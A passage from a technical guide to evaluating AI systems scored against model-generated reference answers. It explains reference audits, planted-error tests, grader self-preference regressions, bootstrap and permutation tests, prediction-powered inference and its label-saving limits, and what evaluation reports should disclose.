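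Medical statisticians have extended the method to allow for shared errors. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five tests for a disease, four of which tended to miss the same patients. When they fitted a model that incorrectly treated the tests' errors as independent, its 95% intervals for the fifth test's specificity (how often it correctly clears a healthy person) contained the true value in only 8% of simulations. When they fitted a model with the correct dependence, the intervals contained the true value in 97% of simulations.

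But *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that the analyst has to know where the dependence lies, and a team that knew which of its models shared which errors would hardly need the method. Keddie and colleagues find that assuming independence is still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect, as scoring against unchecked references does. Checking some facts is simpler than modeling the dependence or assuming independence.

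### Auditing the references

This is the check to do if the team can afford only one. Draw a random sample of questions, have someone look up each answer in the terms or the billing system, and mark each reference right or wrong. To estimate an error rate p to within d either way with 95% confidence, the sample needs to contain

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

questions. For an error rate near 15% and a margin of five percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025 = 196. At five minutes each, the work takes about 16 hours. An error rate near 30% would need 323 questions, and a team with no idea of the rate should plan for 385.

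Next, compare the system's score where the reference is right with its score where the reference is wrong. This is what the help-desk team should expect from an audit of 200 questions:

| Tested system | Matches with 139 right references | Matches with 61 wrong references |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 127 (91%) | 49 (80%) |
| Replacement | 111 (80%) | 4 (7%) |

A correct answer never matches a wrong reference, so every match in the last column is a shared error. This check gives the most direct evidence in this section. The assistant reproduces four out of five wrong references, which is hard to explain by chance or skill.

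The assistant's accuracy is 69.5%, not 91%. The references tend to be right on easy questions, and the assistant does well on those too. Throwing out the wrong references and scoring on the rest would therefore slightly raise a score that is already badly inflated. The replacement's 80% does equal its accuracy, but only because its errors are independent of the references. Using the audit to adjust the score takes a separate calculation.

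Even without the breakdown, the audit gives a minimum for the damage. The right references can account for at most their own share of the matches, so

shared errors ≥ score − share of references that are right.

For the assistant, that is 0.88 − 0.695, or at least 18.5% of all questions. The true figure is 24.5%.

A sample of 196 is large enough to estimate the error rate but may be too small for the breakdown. If 15% of the references are wrong, the sample will contain only about 29 wrong ones, and a match rate of 80% among those has a margin of error of about 15 points. Reducing that margin to 10 points requires about 62 wrong references, which means auditing about 410 questions.

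The sample must include answers that passed, because an answer with the same error as the reference is marked correct. The auditor should also look up each fact before seeing the reference answer, to avoid the anchoring described earlier.

It's worth having a second person repeat part of the work. A few labeling mistakes won't change the results much. When Hossain and colleagues deliberately flipped up to 10% of their correct labels, the average correlation between the models' errors rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But the standard for agreement between auditors should be strict. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had a more experienced team recheck 210 of the answers their annotators had rated. They report that the annotators were 91% accurate, but they counted any rating between the lowest and highest of three expert ratings as accurate, and the average correlation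 between the two teams' ratings was only 0.33.

### Planting known errors

Instead of waiting to find errors, a team can put some in and see whether the evaluation catches them. Where it puts them determines which fault it can find. Suppose the team changes the refund period from 14 days to 21:

| Where the 21 days go | What should happen | The fault if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tested answer | The answer fails | The scorer is too lenient |
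| Only the reference | A correct answer of 14 days fails | The grader overrules its references |
| The document used for the tested answer, but not the facts used for the reference | The answer fails | The references depend on the same document, or the scorer is too lenient |

Lee and colleagues used the design in the middle row. A grader that fails this test is at fault even though it knows the right answer, because it may also overrule a correct reference.

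For the last row, the team plants errors in a copy of the manual, reruns its normal procedure for both the system's answers and the reference answers, and counts how many of the errors cause a mismatch between the two. Nearly all the errors will go undetected if the references come from the same manual, but they should show up as mismatches if the references come from the billing system.

#### The Eval-Pair Matrix experiment

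Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted errors to test whether graders are more lenient toward their own model's mistakes. For each of 300 questions, a model rewrote the supporting passages so that they all supported the same false claim. In one example, the model changed a one-year rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games in the US from 48% to 35%. After checks for problems such as traces of the original figure, 275 questions remained for the main analysis.

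GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered from the altered passages. The same three models graded all the answers against the original passages, without being told what had changed. A model that grades its own answers leniently should miss more of the planted errors in them.

The obvious comparison is between the diagonal of the table, where a model grades itself, and the rest. Graders did about equally well on both, with F1 scores of 84.4 and 83.4. But those cells contain different answers, and Grok's were the hardest for every grader. Selvam and Ghosh therefore compared graders on the same answer:

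difference = own model's verdict − average verdict of the other two graders

A verdict is 1 if the grader flags an error and 0 if it doesn't. Among answers that had adopted the planted claim, graders were about as likely to catch the error in their own model's answers as in other models' answers. The average difference in verdicts was −0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +1.7.

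The results for single models are less consistent, at −3.8 points for GPT, −3.7 for Grok and +6.0 for Gemini. Gemini's score is positive because it is a stricter grader in general, not just of its own answers. It also caught more planted errors than the other graders in GPT's answers (by about 8 points) and in Grok's (by about 4). Strictness roughly cancels in the overall average, because each model grades its own answers once and serves as a comparison twice.

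The one apparent sign of leniency was that, when an answer had avoided the planted claim, the model that wrote it flagged it 4.3 percentage points less often than the other two models did. A person reviewed 25 of the other models' extra flags and found no clear false alarms. In 22 cases the answer contained some other real error, in two the automatic label was wrong, and one was unclear. A team that plants errors should read some of the surprising verdicts before interpreting them.

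The experiment is good evidence about graders that have the correct facts. It doesn't rule out inflated scores from self-generated references, because the planted errors came from altered passages rather than from the models' own errors. The grader had the correct figure and nothing to bias it toward the false one.

### Separating self-preference from quality

When a grader rates qualities such as helpfulness, there may be no single fact to check. A grader that gives its own model the highest ratings may be biased, or its model may write the best answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues separate the two with a regression that uses people's ratings as the measure of quality:

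grader's rating = α + δ + β × people's rating + γ + λ + η + error

Here α is a common starting point, δ is how generous the grader is in general, and β is how closely it follows people's ratings. The term η allows for differences between the qualities being rated. The term γ measures self-preference, which the paper calls self-bias, and is added only when the grader rates answers from its own model. The term λ measures preference for other models from the same family and is added only when the grader rates their answers.

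The paper's illustration uses β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25. With everything else ignored, if people rate two answers at 0.5, the grader gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own. A simple comparison of average ratings would find the same 0.25 difference only if the models wrote equally good answers. It would understate the bias if the grader's model wrote worse answers and overstate it if that model wrote better ones.

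Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied this method to nine models' answers to 596 prompts, with three people rating each answer on six qualities. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than people's ratings could explain. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most averages fell between 0.90 and 1, but that is enough to change the order of closely matched models. The main pattern held in several other versions of the analysis, including one that controlled for length and one that replaced people's ratings with other models' ratings.

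The method depends on people's ratings being a fair measure of quality. If the ratings are noisy, the regression only partly adjusts for quality, and γ includes some of a better model's real advantage. This is a concern here because agreement among the three raters was low after correcting for chance (0.28), although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. The method also assumes that graders and people have the same preferences apart from self-preference. If a grader favors long answers more than people do and its own model writes long ones, the difference will look like self-preference.

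A smaller problem is that the paper uses 90% intervals, so about one of its nine graders would appear biased by chance even if none were. A help-desk team would do better to use 95% intervals and test only the grader it plans to use. The team needs human ratings of answers from at least two systems, one of which uses the same model as the grader.

### Bootstrap intervals and permutation tests

A *bootstrap* shows how much a result depends on which questions happened to be in the test. For the crossed table, it starts with the gap between self-scores and cross-scores on each question. It draws 2,000 questions at random from the original 2,000, allowing repeats, and averages their gaps. Doing this 10,000 times gives 10,000 averages, whose 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles form a 95% interval. For a gap of 0.29, the interval can't extend much more than 0.04 either way, so chance in the choice of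 questions can't explain the gap.

When the software draws a question, it must keep all of that question's answers and verdicts together. Otherwise, ten graders' votes on one answer count as ten independent pieces of evidence. Hossain and colleagues examined comparisons of 100 pairs of answers, with each pair judged by ten graders. On one type of question, 79% of the comparisons were statistically significant when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but 52% were when they treated each pair as one observation. If a model wrote several questions from each page of the manual, the team should draw whole pages for the same reason.

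A *permutation test* estimates how often a result would arise if two things were unrelated. To test whether two systems' errors coincide, an evaluator marks each system right or wrong on every audited question, shuffles one system's marks among the questions, and recalculates the overlap in errors. After 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share that produced at least as much overlap as the real data.

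Some questions are hard for everyone, so researchers usually shuffle only among questions of similar difficulty. Kohli did this with three levels of difficulty, based on how much people disagreed. The shuffled errors had an average correlation of 0.060, compared with 0.391 in the real data, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came close to the real value.

But this version of the test can miss an inflated score. In the help-desk example, the assistant's two runs are independent once we know whether a question is easy or hard. Shuffling within those two groups would show nothing unusual, even though the runs share an error on nearly a quarter of all questions. The test helps explain why errors coincide, but the team should judge inflation by counting how many answers match wrong references.

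### What can cause a false alarm

When a model scores highest against references it wrote, the most common innocent explanation is that it really is better. The strongest of five models, for example, may well deserve to come first on a test that uses its own references. The team can check by comparing the models on independent references. If the model that wrote the original references still leads by the same margin, self-bias does not explain its lead.

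A model can also seem to gain on its own test because competing models had the human benchmark in their training data. Using new, private questions avoids this. With older data, the team can remove questions that may have leaked and check whether the result changes. When Spiro removed 154 such questions from the 568 forecasting questions described earlier, the average correlation between the models' errors barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

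Contamination might also hide a bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found less self-preference in summaries than in open-ended answers, and suggest that the graders may have been trained on the older summarisation datasets and learned which answers people prefer. They couldn't test this because they didn't have the training data.

Refusals can also produce false matches, even though neither answer states anything false. If the reference and the tested answer are both "I can't help with that", exact match awards a point. The team should count these matches separately and decide whether refusing was the right response.

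Finally, the answer key may be wrong, as it apparently was for some questions in the Fermi study. When several models give the same answer and it differs from an expert's reference answer, someone should check the source before calling it a shared error.

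## Correcting the score and reporting it

An audit gives the team the truth about a few hundred answers, which is enough to correct the score on all 2,000:

corrected accuracy = score on all questions + average of (truth − score) on the audited questions

For each audited question, truth is 1 if the tested answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and score is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.

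Suppose the help-desk assistant scores 88% and the team audits 200 questions at random. The earlier example assumed that the assistant's mistakes on a question always take the same form. This time its mistakes vary more, but it fails on almost the same questions in every run. The audit finds:

| | Match | Mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 138 | 2 | 140 |
| Answer is wrong | 36 | 24 | 60 |
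| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

There are 36 false matches, which are shared errors, and 2 false misses, which are correct answers that the scorer marked wrong. (In 22 of the 24 wrong answers that didn't match, the reference had a different mistake, so 60 of the 200 references are wrong.) The corrected accuracy is

0.88 + (140 − 174)/200 = 0.88 − 0.17 = 0.71.

The difference between truth and score is −1 on 36 audited questions, +1 on 2 and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 38/200 − 0.17² = 0.161. The variance of the score itself is 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.106. Together they give

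standard error = √(0.161/200 + 0.106/1,800) = 0.029,

and a 95% interval from 65% to 77%.

The team could also ignore the scores and use only the 200 human labels, which give an accuracy of 0.70 with a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30/200) = 0.032. Reducing the standard error to 0.029 with labels alone would take about 243 labels. The 1,800 unaudited scores therefore improve precision only as much as about 22% more labels would, and an auditor could produce those labels in less than four hours.

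### Prediction-powered inference

This correction is the simplest form of *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which combines a small set of reliable labels with a large set of machine predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) and extended it to medians, regressions and other quantities. They note that for a simple average it is the same as the "difference estimator" from survey statistics. The estimate is unbiased however bad the scores are, meaning it would be right on average over many random audits. Bad scores only make the interval wider.

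Including the scores can make the confidence interval wider than the one from labels alone. In the audit we would expect from the original example, 139 of 200 answers are correct, with 49 false matches and 12 false misses. The correction gives the right accuracy, 69.5%, but its standard error is 0.038, compared with 0.033 from the labels alone. The scores add mostly noise because wrong answers match their references nearly as often as right answers do (80% versus 91%).

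A tuned version, PPI++, avoids most of this by giving the scores a weight λ:

estimate = accuracy on audited questions + λ × (score on unaudited questions − score on audited questions)

With λ = 1 this is the plain correction, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the scores. The best λ is the covariance of truth and score divided by the product of the score's variance and 1 + n/N, where n is the number of audited questions and N the number of unaudited ones. For the new audit the best λ is 0.64, and the scores then add as much precision as 33% more labels would, instead of 22%. For the original example they add as much as about 2% more labels would.

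Tuning adds error when labels are few, because the team has to estimate λ from the same labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, tuned PPI beats using the n labels alone only if the correlation between labels and scores exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.07 for 200 labels and 0.24 for 20. The paper also finds that using the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the result tends to make the interval too narrow. Its remedy is to split the labels into halves, use the λ from each half on the other, and average the two estimates.

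### A limit on the labels saved

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than half, so such small gains are to be expected. A judge here is any source of cheap scores. In their question-answering experiments, it is a model whose answers replace the answer key, as machine-made references do.

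The theorem applies when every answer is either right or wrong, every cheap score is a yes or a no, and people label a random sample. The correction may use the labels and scores but not the content of the questions. The main condition is

0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ accuracy,

where accuracy is the tested model's, and agreement is how often the cheap score gives the correct verdict on the model's answer.

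The first step of the proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimate, to show that no such estimate has lower variance than PPI with the best λ. The scores can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between truth and score. The second step checks every case the condition allows and shows that ρ² never exceeds 0.5, so the factor is at most two.

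We can see where the factor of two comes from with a model that is right on 95% of questions and a judge whose verdicts are also right 95% of the time. At best, the judge flags every wrong answer, which is 5% of the total, and its only mistakes are flagging another 5% that are right. Only half of the flagged answers are then wrong, which we can learn only from human labels. Here ρ² is 0.47, so each human label used with the judge's verdicts gives as much precision as 1.9 human labels alone.

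#### The experiments

Dorner and colleagues used measured correlations to calculate the largest possible gain for real models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gain was equivalent to less than doubling the number of labels, and often far less, except when a leading model of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged six chatbots, the gain was also less than a doubling.

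They tried two ways to exceed the limit. Replacing the judge's chosen answer with the probability the judge gave to the tested model's answer helped consistently, but the gain exceeded two only for models weaker than the judge. Calculating the gain separately for each MMLU subject rarely raised it above two. The theorem still allows larger savings where judging an answer is much easier than producing one.

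The uncorrected scores also ranked models badly. When the key consisted of Llama 3 70B's answers, which were 79% accurate, the order of the ten best models on MMLU changed considerably. The paper proves that the order can reverse completely. This happens on two-option questions if every tested model is right wherever the judge is right, because each additional correct answer then disagrees with the judge and lowers the model's score.

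#### How far the theorem covers self-generated references

References that the assistant wrote are as accurate as the assistant's answers, since the same procedure produced both. This doesn't establish the theorem's condition, which concerns the accuracy of the scores, because a score can be right when the reference is wrong. If the reference gives 30 days, the tested answer gives 21, and both are wrong, the scorer correctly marks the answer wrong. The scores' agreement with the truth is therefore the accuracy of the references plus the share of questions on which the reference and the tested answer are both wrong but differ.

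In the original example, the two sides never make different mistakes. Agreement and accuracy are both 69.5%, so the condition only just holds and the limit of two applies, although the actual gain is only 2%.

In the new audit, agreement is 162/200, or 81%, which is above the model's accuracy of 70%, so the main theorem doesn't apply. A more general version in the paper limits the gain to 2/ε, where ε is the error rate of the scores divided by that of the model. Here ε is 0.19/0.30 = 0.63, so the limit is 3.2. The paper also shows that if the scores do better than chance, ρ² can't exceed the share of wrong answers that the scorer marks wrong. That share is 24/60 = 0.40, which gives a stricter limit of 1.67. The measured ρ² is 0.28, so even with an unlimited number of unaudited questions, each label would be worth only 1.38 labels.

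The stricter result matters more for self-generated references, because every error that an answer shares with its reference lowers that share. If four out of five wrong answers match their references, each label counts for at most 1.25 labels, however many questions the team adds. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning an audit, in which the number of labels needed falls by a fraction of about ρ². For the help desk, that reduction is at most 28%, so a team that wants a much narrower interval has to check more answers.

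#### Correcting a comparison

The correction can also correct the ranking of two systems. In the earlier audit of both, it lowers the assistant from 88% to 69.5% and raises the vendor's replacement from 58% to 80%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies PPI to the difference between two systems' scores on each question. The share of human labels this saves is about the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. In the paper's translation data, judging both systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than judging them on different ones. The help-desk team should therefore audit both systems' answers to the same 200 questions.

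### When the correction fails

#### The audit isn't representative

The correction assumes that scores are wrong in the same way on audited and unaudited questions. Suppose someone audits only easy questions from the original example. The assistant is right on 95% of those but scores 90.5%, so the correction adds 4.5 points and reports 92.5% for an assistant that is right 69.5% of the time. If a team wants extra labels for some topics, it can correct each topic separately and weight the results by the topics' shares of all questions. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for this kind of evaluation, covers both such stratified samples and bootstrap intervals for small audits.

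Checking only the mismatches is a common version of this mistake. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for makers of medical tests, gives an example with 220 patients. A new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%, but both are wrong on 7 of the 211. If researchers recheck only the 9 disagreements and correct the older test's results, agreement rises to 99.5%, but the 7 shared errors remain. The FDA notes that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise agreement. In the help-desk audit, checking only the mismatches would have found the 2 false misses but none of the 36 false matches.

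#### The auditors saw the machine's answer

Anchoring directly affects the corrected score because the correction treats the auditors' labels as the truth. If seeing the assistant's answers leads the auditors to approve half of the 36 false matches, they will count 158 correct answers instead of 140. The corrected score then becomes 0.88 − 0.08 = 0.80, or 80%. A larger audit would narrow the interval around this figure without removing the error.

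#### The system has changed since the audit

The correction of −17 points is valid for only one version of the assistant. Applying it to the replacement's score of 58% would give 41% for a system that is right 80% of the time. The team can reuse the correct answers it looked up if the company's terms haven't changed, but it must compare them with the new system's answers. It also needs new questions if developers have used the audited ones to improve the assistant, because the assistant will then do better on those than on the rest.

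An older method appears to allow reuse. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening, uses the scorer's *sensitivity*, the share of right answers it marks right, and *specificity*, the share of wrong answers it marks wrong:

accuracy = (score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it because it stays valid when the audited and tested answers differ in accuracy, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. PPI is biased in that case.

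This method works poorly with self-generated references. In the help-desk audit, sensitivity is 0.986 and specificity 0.40, so the estimate is 0.28/0.386 = 0.73. Its standard error is about 0.053, much larger than that from the labels alone, because dividing by 0.386 magnifies every sampling error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than this method in large samples. Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the system being tested, since the assistant's mistakes match its own references far more often than the replacement's mistakes do. Reusing the assistant's sensitivity and specificity for the replacement gives an estimated accuracy below zero.

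Usually the failure is harder to spot. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as grader and one audit shared between the models, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The grader was much less accurate on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. PPI with a separate audit for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, and most of its intervals excluded the true difference. When a grader is this poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than picking the estimator with the most favourable result.

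### What to report

AI evaluation has no settled reporting standard. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance released for comment in early 2026, says that consistent practices are only starting to appear. Medical testing has had a usable rule for much longer. When a new test is compared with something other than the best available method, the FDA asks that the result be called "percent agreement" rather than sensitivity or specificity. It also asks for the full two-by-two table, a description of the comparison method, and confidence intervals.

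For an evaluation with machine-made references, the report should give:

1. A name for the measure that says what the scorer compared, such as "agreement with self-generated references". "Accuracy" is only for results checked against the facts.
2. The origin of the tested answers and of the references, including the model version, prompt, documents, sampling settings and any human editing, and who wrote the questions.
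3. The scorer, and whether it uses a model related to the system under test.
4. How many references people checked, how they chose them, what they checked them against, and whether they had seen a machine's answer first.
5. The error rate of the references, with its interval.
6. The self-agreement of the procedure that wrote the references.
7. The audit's two-by-two table, in counts.
8. The corrected accuracy with its interval, the correction method, and the version of the system that the audit covers.

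Fiedler also asks authors to state which sources of random variation the interval accounts for, such as the choice of audited questions, the choice of test questions, or repeated runs of the grader.

The help-desk team's original results paragraph might have read:

> We tested the assistant on 2,000 real customer questions. It achieved an accuracy of 88%.

With the checklist, it becomes:

The assistant's answers matched self-generated references on 88% of 2,000 customer questions. The same model (March version), prompt (version 12), manuals and sampling settings produced the answers and the references in separate runs, and nobody edited either, so this figure measures how often the assistant agrees with itself. The scorer compared the facts in each pair by exact match. For a random sample of 200 questions, a support specialist looked up the correct answer in the company's terms or billing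 system before seeing any machine answer. Of the 200 references, 60 were wrong (30%, 95% interval 24–36%). Of the 174 audited answers that matched their reference, 36 were wrong, and of the 26 that did not match, 2 were right. The accuracy corrected by prediction-powered inference is 71% (95% interval 65–77%). This interval allows for chance in the choice of both audited and unaudited questions. The audit applies only to this version of the assistant.

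The second version is longer and its headline number is 17 points lower, but a manager can use it to decide whether customers should see the assistant's answers about refunds.

### Reading a report that leaves these out

If a report doesn't say where the reference answers came from, its score shows only how often the system agreed with an unknown source. The system's accuracy could be higher or lower than that score.

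If the report gives the error rate of the references but no corrected score, the reader can work out a range. A scorer that recognises correct answers in any wording can only give a wrong verdict where the reference is wrong, so the score and the accuracy differ by at most the references' error rate. A score of 88% with 5% wrong references means an accuracy between 83% and 93%. With 30% wrong references, it means an accuracy between 58% and 82%. The upper limit is 82% because right references can account for at most 70 points of the score, and the 12% of answers that didn't match could all be correct. The other 18 points must be shared errors. (Both ranges ignore sampling error.)

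If a report omits self-agreement, the reader can't compare the score with what a rerun of the reference generator would get. This matters most when the tested system and the references come from the same model or closely related ones. A ranking from such a test is weak evidence that the top system is better, particularly if that system's model wrote the references.

When a report gives a corrected score without an interval, readers can estimate a rough one from the size of the audit. With 200 randomly chosen labels and an accuracy near 70%, the margin is about 6 points either way, so a 3-point lead over a competitor with a similar audit is very weak evidence that the system is better. If the report mentions only that experts "reviewed the failures", the reader should treat its score as uncorrected.
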